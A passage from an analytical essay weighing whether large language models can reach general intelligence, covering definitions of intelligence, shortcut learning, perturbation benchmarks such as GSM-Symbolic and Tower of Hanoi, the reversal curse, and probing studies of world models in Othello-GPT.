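Suppose two systems each read the due date correctly off 90 of 100 invoices from unfamiliar suppliers. System A practised on ten invoices and system B on a million. For simplicity, assume each started with prior knowledge worth ten practice invoices. If the test was equally hard for both, skill and difficulty cancel out in the comparison. The denominators, priors plus practice, are 20 for A and 1,000,010 for B, so A is about 50,000 times as intelligent on this task. The true gap may be wider, because B's million invoices probably included layouts like those in the test, which makes the test less difficult for B.

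But now suppose A is an LLM, and its pretraining taught it as much about invoices as a million practice examples would have done. Its denominator becomes 1,000,010, exactly the same as B's, and the advantage is gone. The verdict on A swings by a factor of 50,000 on a quantity that outsiders can't measure and the lab itself may not know. (It makes little difference whether one files pretraining under priors or under experience, since both go below the line.)

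Defenders of LLMs can reply that a person who learns from ten invoices also has years of reading behind her and a brain shaped by a long evolution. Chollet proposes comparing people and machines on tasks that require only prior knowledge close to what humans are born with, such as a grasp of objects and counting. The ARC tests follow this principle.

Another worry is that people mean more by intelligence than efficiency. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that the everyday notion reduces to efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence. This seems right. A doctor's skill at diagnosis after forty years of cases counts for little in Chollet's formula, but few of her patients would call her unintelligent.

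The measure explains why rising scores can leave Chollet unimpressed. In the abstract of the talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". This is the claim that scaling will fail, restricted to pretraining, and no amount of skill gained from more training data would count against it.

### Rival definitions

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

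$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment. An environment can be any situation that a computer could simulate and that limits the agent's total reward to at most 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would score higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

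Legg and Hutter agree with Chollet that handling a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence. But their formula for intelligence has no term for experience. The weights it gives to environments add up to at most 1, so a finite list of environments carries nearly all of the total weight, and a big enough table of prepared responses to those environments would score almost as well as a perfect learner. A system could therefore meet their definition in principle by covering enough cases in advance, though the table would be absurdly large.

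Legg and Hutter's measure gives more weight to simple environments, which they justify by Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects this justification. Under the weighting, a complex environment such as an accounts office counts for almost nothing because it takes so many bits to describe. Chollet objects to the measure's universality because human intelligence is general only over the kinds of task people face, and he thinks a measure should be limited to those.

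OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brock (2026) writes in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that the company's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. Brock objects that economic value depends on what buyers want. A translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation drives down her rates. ARC Prize calls the economic definition a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

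Both criticisms are fair if the question is what intelligence is. They matter less to someone who only wants to know whether a machine will do most jobs, however it learned them. A system could fail on the most unusual cases and still do most jobs. But training examples could run out for work such as research, which people value because nobody has done it before.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human cognition. Each counts for 10% of the total, and AGI requires 100%. As of October 2025, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and 7 out of 10 in on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-4 got 0. Both models got 0 for storing new long-term memories,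 and GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4 in speed or in retrieving stored knowledge accurately.

Marcus is a co-author, which makes the 30-point rise harder for critics to dismiss. The zero matters just as much, because a model with full marks in the other nine abilities would reach 90% without being able to retain anything it was told yesterday. Only on-the-spot reasoning and memory storage directly test what premise 1 describes, and a system could score well on much of the rest through thorough preparation. Hendrycks and colleagues also state that they measure human-level AI, not its economic effects.

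Bakshi tries to combine two of these traditions, defining general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and deploy competencies in any domain "given sufficient time and information". That qualification drops most of what Chollet added, because a system that needs a million invoices to learn a job a person learns from ten would still meet the definition.

Someone who says LLMs won't reach AGI in Chollet's sense and someone who expects them to reach it in OpenAI's sense by 2028 could both be right. Under OpenAI's economic definition, premise 1 becomes a guess that most jobs regularly involve situations no one could have anticipated in training.

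### Passing a test for the wrong reason

A system can also lack the skill that its score seems to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. In one of its examples, a network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan. Some hospitals see far more pneumonia than others, so knowing the hospital was enough for a decent guess.

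The usual test cannot detect this. Researchers shuffle their data, train on one part and test on the rest, so the same tokens appear in both. A rule based on tokens and a rule based on lungs both pass. Only scans that differ systematically from the training data, such as those from another hospital, can distinguish the two rules.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude. In the X-ray case, more scans from the same hospitals would only confirm the rule, and adding hospitals might not help either, because a network could learn each one's token and pneumonia rate. Collecting equal numbers of sick and healthy patients at every hospital would make the token useless for predicting pneumonia. More data helps when it adds the right kind of variety. The giant, messy text collections used to train LLMs will do this for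 some skills and not others, and the evidence in the 2020 paper can't show which, because it comes mostly from image recognition.

Taking a shortcut also doesn't prove that the learner is stupid. Geirhos and colleagues pass on an anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. The experiment failed as a test of colour vision, but it gave no reason to think that rats can't learn.

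### Between the examples or beyond them

Critics often complain that neural networks interpolate between their training examples and cannot extrapolate beyond them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, used the literal, geometric meanings of these terms. Each example is a point, with one coordinate for each number that describes it. The convex hull of the training set is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points, or the equivalent in more dimensions. A new point counts as interpolation if it lies inside the hull and as extrapolation if it lies outside.

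For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, a new point will almost surely fall outside the hull of the training points unless there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ of them. At $d = 100$ that is 11 trillion, and even a tiny colour photograph has 3,072 coordinates. The same thing happened with the internal representations of a trained image network. Only about 1% of the test images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, fell inside the hull of a million training images, even when just 30 of the network's 512 coordinates were used. Since such networks work well anyway, Balestriero and colleagues concluded that being inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a network will generalise. LeCun was a co-author, so his case against LLMs can't rest on this complaint.

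Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the earlier work had used the wrong coordinates. Suppose two training points lie on a curved road. A point on the road between them is off the straight line between them, so it counts as extrapolation on a map, but as interpolation if position is measured along the road. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128 numbers in a network's last hidden layer and found that eight, or even four, were enough to keep its accuracy. In that smaller space, nearly all the test images were inside the convex hull of the training examples. Closeness to the training examples predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did, and the better networks needed fewer dimensions.

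These were small networks that classified handwritten digits and tiny photographs. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that when data vary in many independent ways, generalising requires extrapolation. Nobody has counted how many independent ways office work varies, so we don't know whether this applies to it.

The dispute also shows that "it only interpolates" is a weak criticism. If a network learns that an invoice's relevant features are its date and the number of days allowed for payment, a new invoice will usually lie between old ones on those two scales, but finding the scales was the hard part. A critic who distinguishes interpolation from extrapolation has to say which scales are meant, and whether the network found them or the developers supplied them.

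### Could a table pass?

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether a person conversing with them by teletype could tell them from a human. A text for edX's course *24.09x Minds and Machines* calls this a behaviourist definition of intelligence. The best-known argument against it comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In his thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour-long test. The machine searches the list for a conversation that starts the same way as the current one, and prints the next line. It replies sensibly to anything the judge types, but only by looking up its replies. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, and that two systems could have the same actual and potential behaviour even if only one of them were intelligent.

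Nobody could build the table. Even if every word left only two sensible choices for the next, there would be $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, conversations of 300 words, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. This doesn't refute Block's argument, which concerns what intelligence is and needs only a table that one can conceive of.

For real machines, though, the size of the table matters. There are about $8 \times 10^{23}$ ordered pairs of twelve-digit numbers, far too many for a model with a trillion parameters to store the answers. If such a model correctly multiplies pairs picked at random, without a calculator, it must be carrying out some procedure. Behaviour can therefore rule out a lookup table, as long as the possible questions vastly outnumber what the system could store and the examiner chooses the test questions after the developers have frozen the system.

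But most critics of LLMs suspect a patchwork of shallow procedures, each of which works over a limited range, rather than a pure lookup table. Such a patchwork would easily fit into a trillion parameters. To detect it, an examiner has to extend the range of questions until a procedure fails, or look inside the network.

### The long tail

Arithmetic supports premise 3. Suppose invoices come in infinitely many formats, ranked from most common to rarest. In many collections, including the words of a text, frequency falls roughly as a power of rank, so items that are each rare together make up a substantial share. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) calculated how well a pure memoriser would do, meaning a system that answers correctly if it has seen the exact case before and fails otherwise.

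Let the format at rank $r$ turn up with probability proportional to $r^{-1.5}$. A format with probability $p$ has usually appeared once the system has seen $1/p$ invoices. After $n$ invoices, the system therefore knows the formats down to about rank $n^{2/3}$, where the probability has dropped to around $1/n$. The combined probability of everything beyond rank $k$ shrinks as $k^{-1/2}$, and putting $k = n^{2/3}$ gives $n^{-1/3}$. With probabilities that add up to 1, Hutter's integral gives about $0.94\,n^{-1/3}$:

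| Invoices seen | Chance that the next one is in an unseen format |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.4% |
| 8,000 | 4.7% |
| 1 million | 0.94% |
| 1 billion | 0.094% |

Halving the share of unseen cases takes eight times the data, and cutting it to a tenth takes a thousand times. An office that handles a hundred invoices a day would still meet an unfamiliar format about once a day after a million examples. These multiples depend heavily on the exponent. Halving takes four times the data if frequencies fall as $r^{-2}$ and 2,048 times if they fall as $r^{-1.1}$. No one knows the exponent for the situations that come up in working life, or even how to count those situations.

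The exponent of 1/3 falls between the original and re-fitted exponents for data in Hoffmann's scaling formula, but this doesn't show that LLMs are memorisers working through progressively rarer cases. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) derives the same power law from a general model of learning from repeated experience, and the law's shape mainly reflects how often different situations occur. Three distinct mechanisms produce similar curves, so we can't infer the learner's structure from its curve.

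*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes a learner that picks up rules for building examples, where some rules are much more common than others. The share of rule uses it hasn't yet mastered falls with the same exponent as the memoriser's share of unseen cases. A smooth scaling curve is therefore not evidence for or against premise 2.

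Rules still matter a great deal in practice, because a learned rule covers cases the learner has never seen. Suppose dates can be written with the day, month and year in three orders, with any of five separators, with the month as a number or as a name in any of twenty languages, and with the year in two or four digits. Those 31 parts combine into 630 formats. A memoriser has to see all 630, while a system that learns the parts and how they combine can read formats it has never seen. Hutter calls the memoriser totally unrealistic as a model of deep learning, and notes that generalising to similar new inputs is central to nearly all interesting machine learning. Novikov's basic model also leaves out generalisation.

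But the 31 parts don't include the week of the financial year. Some rules are rare too, and a system that has no rule for a case has to form one on the spot from very few examples. Chollet wants to measure how efficiently a system does this. Premise 3 is true if it means that no store of cases or rules will ever cover everything. People run out of rules as well, and they misread some invoices and call the supplier about others. For most paid work the standard is a competent person's error rate, and the arithmetic gives no reason why a large enough stock of rules couldn't meet it.

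## Tests that change the wording or size of a problem

If Premise 2 is right and LLMs gain from scale mainly by covering more cases, a model that solves a problem should often fail when someone changes the parts that don't matter, much as the X-ray network failed on scans from new hospitals. The bookkeeper could test this by renaming a supplier, doubling the amounts, adding a remark about the weather, or handing over forty invoices instead of four. A system that has learned how due dates work should handle all of these changes, except perhaps the forty invoices, where a tired person would also make mistakes.

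*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of school mathematics problems that differ only in the characters' names or in how a number is written, such as "60 percent" for "60%". It counts a flip whenever a model solves the original but not the reworded version. Flips in the other direction need to be counted too, because a model that is slightly unreliable on everything will also fail some originals and solve their reworded versions. If both kinds of flip are equally common, the change of wording made no difference on average.

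### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

The best-known test of this type is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It uses 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of word problems that need only the four basic operations. Each question was made into a template and used to generate 50 versions with new names and numbers. *GSM-Symbolic* also includes harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant remark. In one of these, models had to count the kiwis Oliver picked over three days, and were told that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini wrongly subtracted those five from the total.

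These are the scores, in percent, for four of the 25 models:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two conditions added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that LLMs cannot reason logically and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data.

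The drop from the first column to the second is the weakest part of their case. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows for some questions being hard in every version. Only eight models' scores changed significantly. For five of those, the effect disappeared under all four other prompt formats they tried. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and controlling for this removed half of the remaining significant effects. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their differences are not significant under the assumptions of another group of critics.

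Eight out of 20 is still far more than the one false alarm expected at the usual 5% threshold. With only 100 original questions, a model that gets 90% right has a sampling error of about three points, so the test can easily miss a small drop. Some of the small models had probably seen the original questions in training.

Even a real fall from 95% to 90% is hard to interpret. Suppose a model has memorised half of the original questions and can solve 90% of problems it has never seen. It would score 95% on the originals and 90% on the new versions, so a drop of only five points can hide a lot of memorisation in a model that still generalises well. The drop mainly measures how much memorisation raised the original score. The score on the altered problems is the better guide to generalisation, and GPT-4o got 94.9% on those.

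The irrelevant remarks lowered scores much more, and Długosz and colleagues did not re-test them. Phi-3-mini's score fell from 80.7% to 18%. Llama-3-8B did no better even when shown eight worked solutions to the same question without the remark. Models seem to have learned to use every number in a word problem.

But some of these remarks could mislead a careful person too. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer, 60 dollars, ignores the donation. Both o1-preview and o1-mini calculated the difference for what was left, 39 dollars, and a person who assumes that every word in a question matters might do the same. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, reprints an older example in which Jessica is six years older than Claire, and Claire will be 20 in two years. The added remark is that twenty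 years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age, which would make him 32 now, with a daughter of 18. Jessica is still 24, but the implausible ages give a careful reader a reason to hesitate.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that new numbers can also change a problem, because they alter its mathematical constraints. Recent tests are stricter about what they change. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) grades its changes by severity, and when a change is meant to preserve the meaning, it accepts only versions that keep the original numbers and answer.

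The table also shows a weakness disappearing in o1-preview. Compared with changing only the numbers, adding two conditions to a problem lowered Gemma's score by 37 points and GPT-4o's by seven, but didn't lower o1-preview's. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, a month before the Apple team published its test, so the company can't have trained the model on those questions. Training on similar problems doesn't produce this result either. When Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a small model on 10,000 problems with one added condition, it improved slightly on that kind and got worse on problems with two.

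### Longer problems

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves. The rules and the method stay the same as the stack grows, so the puzzle tests whether a model that can solve it with a few disks can also solve it with many.

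In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models had to list every move without running a program. Claude was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks (127 or 255 moves) and then fell to zero, and giving the models the algorithm didn't help. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were far from their output limit.

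In another puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The models mostly failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities beyond a certain complexity.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply published the same month and largely written by Claude Opus, made two main objections. First, long lists of moves run up against output limits, and one model had stopped with the note "to avoid making this too long". Second, the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, so the models had been scored zero for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several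 models did very well, though there were too few trials for firm statistics.

The objection about the river was correct. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the disputed cases from their revised paper, along with towers of more than 12 disks, and replied that the models were already failing at three pairs. The objection about output limits is weaker. By Lawsen's own corrected figures, the limits leave room for about 12 disks. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255, so they were making illegal moves and not merely stopping early.

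Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so no single answer was long, and it still had trouble at around eight disks. The same model solved the river puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work, so the number of moves was not what made the river puzzle hard.

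Lawsen's short program is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise and a model may recall it. Shojaee and colleagues compare the use of programs to a student who lets software do the integrals in a mathematics exam. That is a fair reason to ban programs when testing what the network does unaided, but it doesn't support the claim that the full recipe will fail, because the full recipe includes programs.

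A better explanation of the collapse appeared in January 2026. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, start from the attention mechanism, the part of the network that looks up the relevant earlier tokens. Each lookup is slightly off. In a long list made of the same few symbols, the small errors tend to push in the same direction instead of cancelling out, so the total error grows in proportion to the length $c$. The answer goes wrong when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two fitted numbers, a noise rate $r$ and the number $q$ of directions in which the output could plausibly go wrong. For $q = 2$ it reduces to

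$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

If a model is right 98% of the time at some length, the formula gives 62% at twice that length, 22% at four times and 6% at eight times. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so adding three disks is enough to cause the drop to 6%. If the model's errors were independent, it would still be right 85% of the time with three more disks.

Raju and Netrapalli checked the formula on eight kinds of task, including Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts to DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. It fitted well in most cases and failed completely in one. If they are right about Hanoi, the models had the correct procedure but carried it out noisily. That is a serious defect for work that needs accuracy, but not the one premise 2 describes, because the long puzzle requires no additional rules. A good fit can't rule out other causes, though, and Raju and Netrapalli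 found some signs that models use inconsistent methods for arithmetic, which is closer to the patchwork that critics suspect. *LEAD* (2026) uses a design that could help separate noisy execution from faulty methods. The prompt supplies the strategy, and the model has to report each move and the resulting position, so an examiner can tell whether the model chose a bad move or lost track of a disk.

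### The same knowledge put to another use

A test can also keep the knowledge the same and change how the model has to use it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Each of these facts appeared in 30 paraphrases, always with the description before the name. The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when prompted with the name. For other facts, which it had learned with the name first, the model given a description rated the right name no more probable than a random one.

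"The Reversal Curse" is less convincing in its test with real people. GPT-4 named a parent for 79% of the celebrities, but given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. The test kept only pairs where GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly, which guarantees a lopsided result. Also, most texts that mention a film star's mother name the star first.

GPT-4 easily reverses a fact that is in its prompt, so it can draw the inference, and the failure comes from how training stores facts. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) largely repaired the failure by also training on the text backwards, with names kept intact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined how such repairs work. Reversal succeeded only if training had made the model predict the item it would later have to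 recall, and the network seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. The failure went away because training covered the other direction too, which is the clearest support for premise 2 in this group of experiments.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But even when they had defined a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the time at producing an example of it and 40% of the time at editing one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and afterwards recognised that it didn't.

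Mancoridis and colleagues found that models had a failure rate of 0.55 when judging whether something is an example. They scaled this rate so that 1 means guessing, so a rate of 0.55 corresponds to wrong answers in about 27% of cases.

Their argument about exams matters more than the rates. An exam can test understanding with only a few questions because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who can define a haiku, for example, can nearly always recognise one. If models misunderstand in other ways, a high mark in a human exam tells us less about a model than about a student. This would weaken a lot of the evidence people cite for LLMs, including some of the rising benchmark scores.

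In a second experiment, the models judged their own examples. On the same scale, GPT-4o scored 0.64 for self-contradiction and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. The lower score is not enough to show rapid progress, because a model can be consistently wrong. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 and still failed 52% of the editing tasks.

### New combinations of familiar steps

Outsiders rarely know what data commercial models were trained on. To avoid this problem, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small models from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned to replace each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and to move the first letter to the end. The training examples combined these operations in pairs, and the models wrote out the intermediate string before the answer, as a small-scale version of the written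 reasoning in large models.

Zhao and colleagues trained models to apply pairs of operations to strings of letters. They left out one pair, moving the first letter to the end twice, which turns ABCD into BCDA and then CDAB. The models scored 100% on the pairs used in training but 0.01% on the missing pair, even though that operation appeared in other training pairs. On the missing pair, the models wrote the right intermediate steps and then gave the wrong answer. Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four.

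This failure is complete, and ambiguous wording can't explain it. But these models were trained only on two operations on letters, so their training gave them little basis for learning that operations in general can be recombined. A large model's training data combines a great many procedures in many different ways. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they trained two existing open models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the same letter tasks, which helps their case a little. Their theorem doesn't help it, because it only sets an upper bound on the error. The bound rises as the test moves away from the training data, and for a completely unseen combination it is at least twice the largest possible error, so the theorem allows failure there but doesn't predict it.

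When Zhao and colleagues added examples of the missing combination, a share of about 0.015% was enough for the models to generalise quickly. In a set of all 456,976 four-letter strings, that would be about 69 strings. The models learned the rule from these examples rather than just memorising them, although they couldn't derive it from the operation they already knew.

### People, and the models of 2026

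None of these studies tested people on the same altered problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that nobody would expect such variation from a schoolchild who really understood the mathematics, and Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no person would make. Berglund and colleagues leave open whether people also have a reversal curse. People may well have a mild one, since most adults can recite the alphabet quickly but would struggle to recite it backwards.

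Around 1980, French researchers told primary-school pupils that a ship had 26 sheep and 10 goats on board, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children combined the numbers and gave an age. School had taught them to answer word problems by doing arithmetic, and their mistake didn't show that they could never learn to reason. Similarly, a model's failure on the problem about Oliver's kiwis is evidence about that model, but much weaker evidence about what further training can do. The fair comparison for the Tower of Hanoi would be a person writing down 255 moves without touching a disk or checking the work, and most people would probably make a mistake.

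Much of the research published in 2026 still uses old or small models. Długosz and colleagues re-tested the open models of 2024, and Raju and Netrapalli used models from 2025. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (November 2026) covers four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. None of these studies shows whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would subtract the small kiwis or lose track of an eight-disk tower. The old numbers are therefore not established facts about current models, but no one has shown that the problems are gone.

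The Riemann proof is indirect evidence that LLMs can now carry out long chains of exact steps when each step can be checked. The proof has 17.4 million lines, and the computer would have rejected it if a single step had been false. This doesn't show how well the network would do alone with a list of disk moves.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* also shows how counting failures can exaggerate a model's fragility. It takes problems that a model solved on every attempt, measures accuracy on up to seven kinds of altered version, and labels the success "spurious" if the worst drop is 25 points or more. If a model has a 90% chance of solving every version, original or altered, and gets ten attempts at each, it may solve the original all ten times. There is then about a 40% chance that it solves at least one of the seven altered versions seven times or fewer, and its success is labeled spurious through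 bad luck. More attempts would reduce the exaggeration but not remove it, because the method selects perfect scores and then looks for the worst result.

A later model may pass a test like this because it generalises better or because its developers trained it on the test. Apple's templates have been public since 2024, and anyone can generate unlimited practice questions from them. A pass by a 2026 model would therefore be much weaker evidence of generalisation than o1-preview's 94% on harder questions that nobody had yet published.

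Several of the published failures shrank or vanished within about a year: those on extra conditions, those on large river crossings (once the puzzles were solvable) and, in some models, the self-contradictions. Defenders of LLMs often expect the remaining failures to follow the same pattern. But labs can fix the failures that critics publish, and nobody knows how many remain unpublished. The forecast needs evidence that failures nobody had targeted also disappear. The o1-preview result is one good example, but it isn't enough on its own to support a general forecast.

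### What survives of premise 2

If "covering more cases" means storing individual problems, premise 2 is false for models like GPT-4o, which scored as well on thousands of versions with different numbers as on the original questions. It is false even for Zhao's tiny models, which could learn a whole rule from a few examples.

A narrower premise still holds, which is that models often need training that covers each kind of operation, and each direction in which they will have to use a fact, because they don't reliably work out one from another. The evidence for this is good for facts stored in the parameters and for small models trained on narrow data. There is little evidence for leading models that reason at length, which are the models that the full-recipe version of the failure claim is about. The bookkeeper's model can read an invoice from a supplier that wasn't in its training data.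 But if its training only went from invoice numbers to clients, it may not be able to go from a client to the invoice numbers unless someone puts the list in its prompt.

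## Whether language models build models of the world

Tests that rename a supplier or add disks to a tower measure only a model's answers, but LeCun's version of premise 4, that LLMs lack a world model, is about what produces those answers. In small networks, researchers can check for a world model directly by looking for a representation of the situation in the network's internal numbers, altering it, and seeing whether the answers change to match.

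### What counts as a world model

In reinforcement learning, a world model is usually a separate component that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a large network to make these predictions, then a small controller that learned to act with its help. Engineers build the world model into such a system deliberately. The question about LLMs is whether a network trained only to predict tokens has formed one anyway.

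Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turned this into a definition that researchers can test. Let $w$ be the state of the world that produced the input, for instance a position in a board game. Let $m(w)$ be a simplified description of it, such as which piece stands on which square, and let $z(w)$ be the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The network contains a world model if some simple function $g$, usually a linear one, recovers the description:

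$$g(z(w)) \approx m(w)$$

The function has to be simple, because a complicated one could work out the board by itself. An equally simple function must not be able to read the description from the input, because then the network would not have had to learn it. Nor should such a function be able to read the description from the output, because then the task would have forced the network to compute it. The description also has to affect what the network does. A lookup table that plays perfect noughts and crosses contains no world model under this definition. The definition leaves out the effects of actions, which LeCun cares about most.

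That leaves three questions about any network: whether it represents the state of its world, whether it uses that representation, and whether the representation helps with tasks it wasn't trained for. The bookkeeper's model might track internally who owes what without using this when it drafts a letter. Or it might use the balances in letters but be unable to turn them into a cash forecast.

### A board inside the network

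In the board game Othello, a player flips the opponent's discs by trapping a line of them between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of squares in the order of play. The network was not given the board or the rules, and was trained only to predict the next move. Its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

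They then looked for the board with a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations in mid-game and guesses whether each square is empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than about 27% on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong on the trained network but about 26% wrong on an untrained one, so the probe wasn't simply working out the board from the list of moves.

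Even if a probe can recover the board from the network's activations, the network might not use it. To test this, the researchers chose a square that the probe classified as white and changed the activations until the probe classified it as black. They repeated the edit in each later layer, since these layers can restore the old colour from information the edit didn't touch. If the network uses the board, the moves it then predicts as legal should fit the altered position. These predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per position, whereas the original predictions had 2.68 when judged against the altered board. The method worked just as well on positions that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59, and the network could not have learned those answers directly from its training games.

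The linear probes had failed because the researchers trained them to label each disc black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that the same network, which plays both sides, represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A linear probe trained on those labels recovers the board with over 99% accuracy, according to *From Tokens to States* (2026). Yuan and Søgaard got similar results in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) after training seven existing language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game.

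Critics have a good reply, which is that the network represents the board accurately but updates it with the patchwork of shallow procedures they suspect in LLMs. A 2024 analysis of Othello-GPT found many local rules. One is that if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. A person would use one flipping rule for the whole board. Local rules can cover nearly everything on a board of 64 squares, but it is an open question whether they could cover nearly everything that happens in an office.

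### A good map and bad directions

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, did a similar experiment with the streets of Manhattan. They trained networks on taxi routes, each written as an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. Nearly all the next turns the networks predicted were legal, and a probe could usually identify the taxi's location.

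But a model's ability to produce legal next steps can be weak evidence that it has a map. The paper's example is a version of Connect Four on a grid 1,000 rows high, where players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no knowledge of the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are almost never full.

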